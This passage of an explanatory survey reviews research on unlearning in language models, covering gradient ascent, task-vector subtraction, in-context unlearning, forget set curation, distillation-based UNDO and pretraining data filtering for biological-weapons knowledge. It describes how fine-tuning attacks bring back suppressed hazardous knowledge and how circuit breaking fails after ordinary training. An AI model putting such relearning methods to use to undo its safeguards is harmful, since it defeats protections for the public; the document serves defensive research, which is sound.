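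Yao and colleagues were interested in alignment. In their preprint they said they were "among the first" to explore unlearning in language models, but in the conference version they called their method the first. They described the Harry Potter paper as concurrent work and objected to the false answers its method produced. They set aside an earlier method for controlling a model's output because it needed examples of good answers. The preprint doesn't cite Jang and colleagues, although both methods use gradient ascent. They credited that technique to research on classifiers.

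The omission is odd, because that same month a fourth group called the earlier method "the only available baseline" for unlearning in language models (Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju, 2023, *In-Context Unlearning*).

The claims about token sequences and about an effective technique can both stand if read narrowly. The conference version's claim can't.

### The pattern that later work inherited

*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 180 papers published since 2021. It sorts methods by whether developers intervene during training, after training or while the model is answering, and it calls adjusting a trained model's weights the main methodology. Gradient ascent is its representative baseline for methods that train on text. The standard setting in the survey starts with a trained model and a known forget set. When a request concerns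 a whole person or book, researchers usually turn it into a list of sample texts and use that as the forget set.

Methods that intervene during training remain a minority. Most of them apply sharding only to a later fine-tuning stage, and some save storage by training small added modules instead of whole copies of the model. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, consider sharding rarely practical for modern language models. They begin their account of optimisation methods with the loss used by Jang and colleagues. They then call gradient ascent "notoriously unstable at scale" and describe the corrections that others added.

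Later experiments follow the same pattern as the early ones. The TOFU and WMDP benchmarks each supply a forget set. Das and Roy still compared their method with gradient ascent in November 2026. Researchers almost always report both forgetting and utility, as the early groups did.

The methods themselves changed considerably. Many now use a retain set or an objective that limits gradient ascent, such as negative preference optimisation. Some newer methods train only on the tokens that carry the unwanted knowledge, or give those tokens more weight. This addresses Eldan and Russinovich's objection that most of the words in a forget set are ordinary English.

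It is harder to say how much of this the early papers caused. Reversing the loss is an obvious approach, and researchers had used it on image classifiers before anyone tried it on a language model. Later experiments may also include a method mainly because it is easy to beat. The surveys show that the pattern persisted, but not that later researchers took it from any one of the three groups.

### Subtracting a task vector

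Some early researchers took other routes. In December 2022, two months after the first gradient ascent paper, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, proposed teaching a copy of the model the unwanted behaviour and then subtracting what the copy had learned:

task vector τ = fine-tuned weights − original weights

new weights = original weights − λτ

The constant λ sets how much of τ to subtract, and the developer chooses it by testing several values on held-out data. If fine-tuning on abusive comments moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.58, its entry in τ is 0.08. With λ = 0.5, the new weight is 0.50 − 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.46. The developer needs examples of the behaviour but doesn't have to find the training text that caused it.

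Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on highly toxic online comments. They used a classifier to check 1,000 outputs from each version of the model for toxicity, and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text to check general ability.

| Version of GPT-2 Large | Toxic outputs (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57 | 16.6 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0 | more than 10¹⁰ |
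| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8 | 17.2 |
| Random vector of the same size | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Task vector subtracted | 0.8 | 16.9 |

Subtracting the vector removed most of the toxic outputs and barely changed the perplexity, while subtracting a random vector had no effect, so the direction of the change mattered. Gradient ascent destroyed the model, and Yao and colleagues ran into the same collapse ten months later when they used it to remove harmful answers.

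Subtraction also worked on image classifiers. The largest one lost 45.8 percentage points of accuracy on the tasks it was meant to forget and 2.6 points on ImageNet. Ilharco and colleagues found that the vectors for different tasks are usually close to perpendicular, which may explain why subtracting one harms the others so little. But these tests measure only outputs. Anyone with the language model's new weights could fine-tune them on toxic comments again, which should move them back in roughly the direction of τ.

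Researchers still use task vectors, but they now subtract the whole vector less often. Fine-tuning on toxic comments also teaches a model things unrelated to toxicity, such as how people write online, and subtracting the whole vector removes those too. *Ethos*, a 2024 method described by Lizzo and Heck, splits the vector into components and subtracts only the harmful ones. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that plain task vectors could not reduce toxicity in Llama-2-7B effectively without harming performance on other tasks. Its method compares the toxic vector with those of seven unrelated models, including ones trained on physics books and Roman novels, removes whatever they share, and subtracts the rest. This preserved accuracy on reasoning and general knowledge.

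### Unlearning inside the prompt

Pawelczyk and colleagues left the weights alone. Their method suits a customer who can only send prompts to a company's model, and it relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Suppose a model has learned to rate people's credit, and Alice, whose rating was "positive", asks for her record to be deleted. The operator builds each prompt in three steps:

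1. Write out Alice's record with a different rating, such as "neutral".
2. Add two to six other training records with their correct ratings.
3. Add the new case and let the model predict its rating.

The false rating is meant to cancel the extra confidence the model gained by training on the true one. The correct examples keep the model from overcorrecting.

To test this, Pawelczyk and colleagues simulated an attacker who sees the model's loss on a record and guesses whether the model trained on it and then unlearned it, or never trained on it. They set the attack so that it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the models that had never trained on the record. If unlearning is perfect, the attack should also flag only 1 per cent of the unlearned models. In 14 of 16 comparisons on a model with 1.1 billion weights, prompting came closer to this rate than gradient ascent. With five or ten deletions,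 gradient ascent did worse than leaving the model unchanged. Prompting needed both the false label and the record to be forgotten, rather than a random one.

The results were weaker when the task was answering questions about a passage:

| | Caught by the attack (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 records, before | 2.41 | 72.0 |
| 5 records, after | 1.83 | 68.7 |
| 10 records, before | 2.47 | 72.2 |
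| 10 records, after | 1.40 | 60.3 |

There was little leakage to remove, and removing part of it for ten records lowered accuracy by about 12 points. Pawelczyk and colleagues estimated these rates from only ten trained models, so small differences may not mean much.

The method is flawed as a response to an erasure request because, to make the model forget Alice, the operator must keep her record and put it in every prompt, where an attacker might extract it. Pawelczyk and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest using the method as a temporary fix until the developer can update or retrain the model. They also note that prompts grow with every deletion, and that it is unclear how to apply the method to open-ended writing.

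Later work kept the idea of unlearning through the prompt but dropped the false labels. *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) objects that the original experiments tested text classification instead of knowledge, and that producing wrong outputs isn't true forgetting. It proposes a way to withhold knowledge depending on the context, and its subtitle describes the models as pretending to forget. Qiu and colleagues' survey treats methods that change the input or output as an established category, though these methods suppress information without removing it.

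### Editing one fact at a time

Model editing began as a way to correct facts in a model, and Patil and colleagues later tried using it to delete them, with limited success. A developer who edits a model to name a new prime minister knows what the answer should be. Qiu and colleagues see having a known answer as the main difference between editing and unlearning, where there may be no replacement answer to aim for.

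SERAC, an editing system, stores corrections in a separate memory and uses a second model to answer questions those corrections affect. Lizzo and Heck class such systems as a form of unlearning but note that they leave the original weights unchanged.

Model editing has mostly continued as a separate field that aims to keep models up to date. Its main contribution to unlearning is the practice of locating knowledge before changing it, which Qiu and colleagues think could make unlearning more precise. LOCUS, Das and Roy's method, also locates knowledge first, but it targets a whole subject instead of one fact.

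### Someone has to choose the forget set

The early groups already had the text they wanted a model to forget. But a songwriter who asks a company to stop its model from reciting a song doesn't know which documents the model learned the words from, and the company may not know either. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) studied how to identify the text to forget, a step they call forget set curation.

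Song lyrics can be scattered widely through training text. Five-word sequences found in one collection of training text cover 94.2 per cent of Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up". The matches come from at least 147 documents, and copies and fragments appear in places such as a Python file and a restaurant review. About a fifth of "Red Terror" by The Weeknd matched text collected before the song's release, because it quotes a poem from 1910. Deleting every page of lyrics would miss much of this material.

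The CleanSlate benchmark contains 4,616 hit songs and 50 books. It counts a passage as extractable if the model, given 100 characters, has at least a one in 1,000 chance of producing the next 100 exactly. Each unlearning request names 50 works. A search program finds text for the forget set, an unlearning method trains the model on it, and the test counts how many extractable passages disappear, both from the requested works and from all the others. The test also checks that the model can still answer factual questions about the works, such as where the Dursleys make Harry Potter sleep.

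The table shows averages for three models with seven to eight billion weights. The keyword search ranks documents by the words they share with the requested work. In the other condition, Jha and colleagues skipped the search and put the test passages directly in the forget set. UNDIAL trains a model on its own predictions after adjusting the logits. General ability is the average change on six benchmarks.

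| Forget set | Method | Requested passages suppressed (%) | Other passages suppressed (%) | General ability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | SimNPO | 10.5 | 18.7 | −0.2 |
| Keyword search | UNDIAL | 98.2 | 83.5 | −1.3 |
| Keyword search | RMU | 32.8 | 35.5 | −12.7 |
| Test passages | SimNPO | 100.0 | 84.9 | −5.1 |
| Test passages | UNDIAL | 100.0 | 84.1 | +0.1 |
| Test passages | RMU | 67.5 | 66.1 | −5.9 |

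Every combination of method and forget set that made the requested songs hard to extract did the same to most of the other songs. The choice of forget set determined whether SimNPO had almost no effect or suppressed the songs completely, but it hardly affected suppression with UNDIAL, so better searching alone would not have solved the problem.

Jha and colleagues compared searches using forget sets of different sizes, and a larger set also meant more training steps, so the comparison is rough. The test covers only exact wording. It also counts the suppression of any other work as damage, though a company might be glad if its model stopped reciting other people's copyrighted lyrics. The loss matters more for the books, because most of them are in a public-domain library. The damage could also extend to facts. After SimNPO training on the test passages, one Qwen model's accuracy on questions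 about the works fell by 21.9 points.

Another response is to generate the forget set from the model itself. In *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), the developer provides only prompts about the information to be forgotten. The model answers them, a second language model turns the answer into a training text, and the gradients on that text help identify which weights to change. This avoids searching the training data, but it can work only on knowledge that the prompts bring out.

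### Starting again with fresh weights

Relearning tests had shown that unlearned material often returns after brief training. To find out whether a better unlearning objective could prevent this, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested an ideal one in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*.

They trained one small model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and another on the English alone. The English-only model is the retrained model for the task of forgetting Korean. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the retrained model's predictions on both languages until the two gave nearly the same outputs. For comparison, they trained a model with random starting weights to copy the same predictions. This copying is called distillation, and the model that copies is the student.

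All three models now behaved alike, but when Lee and colleagues trained them on Korean, the formerly bilingual model relearned it much faster than the other two. The student with random starting weights learned it about as slowly as the retrained model. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern with models that had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

The likely reason is that distillation compares only outputs. Once the student's predictions match the teacher's, the loss is close to zero and training changes little else. A student that starts from the original weights can reach that point by suppressing its Korean output while keeping the underlying ability, whereas a student that starts from random weights has no Korean ability to suppress and learns only from the teacher's predictions. A model can therefore match a retrained model's outputs perfectly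 and still retain the material it was meant to forget.

Developers don't have a retrained model to copy, so Lee and colleagues next used an imperfect teacher. They unlearned Korean or multiplication with standard methods, including RMU and gradient ascent combined with ordinary training, then distilled the result into a randomly initialised student. The students resisted relearning much better than their teachers did, in some cases almost as well as a retrained model. The teacher's quality mattered, and RMU did worst on arithmetic, where the teacher had kept only 62 per cent accuracy on addition and subtraction and could still solve 6.8 per cent of the problems it was meant to forget.

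Training a student from nothing is expensive. A cheaper version, called UNDO, damages the unlearned model instead of replacing it:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise

The unlearned model is unchanged at α = 0 and entirely random at α = 1 and β = 1. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, an unlearned weight of 0.80 and a noise value of 0.50 give 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.35. The developer then distils the undamaged unlearned model into the damaged one until the damaged model recovers at least 95 per cent of the undamaged model's performance on the retain set, or has gone through the training data once. A larger α makes relearning slower, but the repair also takes longer.

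At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining with 60 to 80 per cent of the compute. That saving is modest, and the method still takes far longer than the few minutes of fine-tuning that made unlearning attractive. UNDO saves more on labelling, because retraining requires someone to find all the unwanted text, while UNDO needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the training data. Many developers already distil large models into smaller ones to reduce running costs, and for them applying unlearning to the large model first would add little expense.

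The clearest results come from artificial tasks and language models with only 100 million weights. Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on WMDP with Gemma-2-2B, a two-billion-weight model from Google. It slowed relearning, but the average MMLU score fell by 4.88 per cent, and other methods offered a similar balance between forgetting and utility. They suspect the cause was too little repair, since they distilled on only 0.015 per cent as much text as the original training used.

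### Leaving the text out before training

In his 2023 research agenda, Casper proposed, among other things, choosing training data carefully, and two years later he helped lead a large test of the idea. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with text related to biological weapons and some without it.

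Their filter first flags documents containing two or more terms from the WMDP biology forget set, such as "pathogen". This step takes almost no compute and keeps the rest, more than 90 per cent of the collection. A small classifier then selects which flagged documents to remove. The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 data-centre chips, and the classifier used less than 1 per cent as much compute as training did. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, more than 8 per cent of the total.

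O'Brien and colleagues needed a better test of the result, because they found that always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the WMDP biology questions. They removed questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone. They also made a version that never shows the model the four options together and instead compares the probability the model gives to each answer. The filtered models scored at about chance on that version and showed no measurable loss of general knowledge.

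Filtering the training data provides a reference model trained without the hazardous material, which Li and colleagues lacked when they introduced WMDP. The reference is imperfect because the filter also removed many harmless documents that contained the listed terms.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on biology papers from the forget set to see how quickly the knowledge would appear. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected only after training. Some of those other models were protected by circuit breaking, which, like RMU, disrupts activations on dangerous text. That protection also failed quickly after training on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The filtered models learned no hazardous biology from those articles, as one would expect, because they had none to recover.

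Ten thousand steps is still a small obstacle, because the attack took only about 17 hours on two chips and anyone able to run it could run it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be harder for an attacker to get. They cite the WMDP datasets and tests, which cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

Filtering also does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. When the researchers supplied a paper's abstract with a question about it, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

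Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. Other researchers found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, while a model can be rude or compliant without any special knowledge. If they are right, filtering would do little to prevent the abusive answers that Yao and colleagues wanted to remove. Filtering also has to happen before training, so a person who later asks for their data to be erased would have to wait for the developer to train another model.
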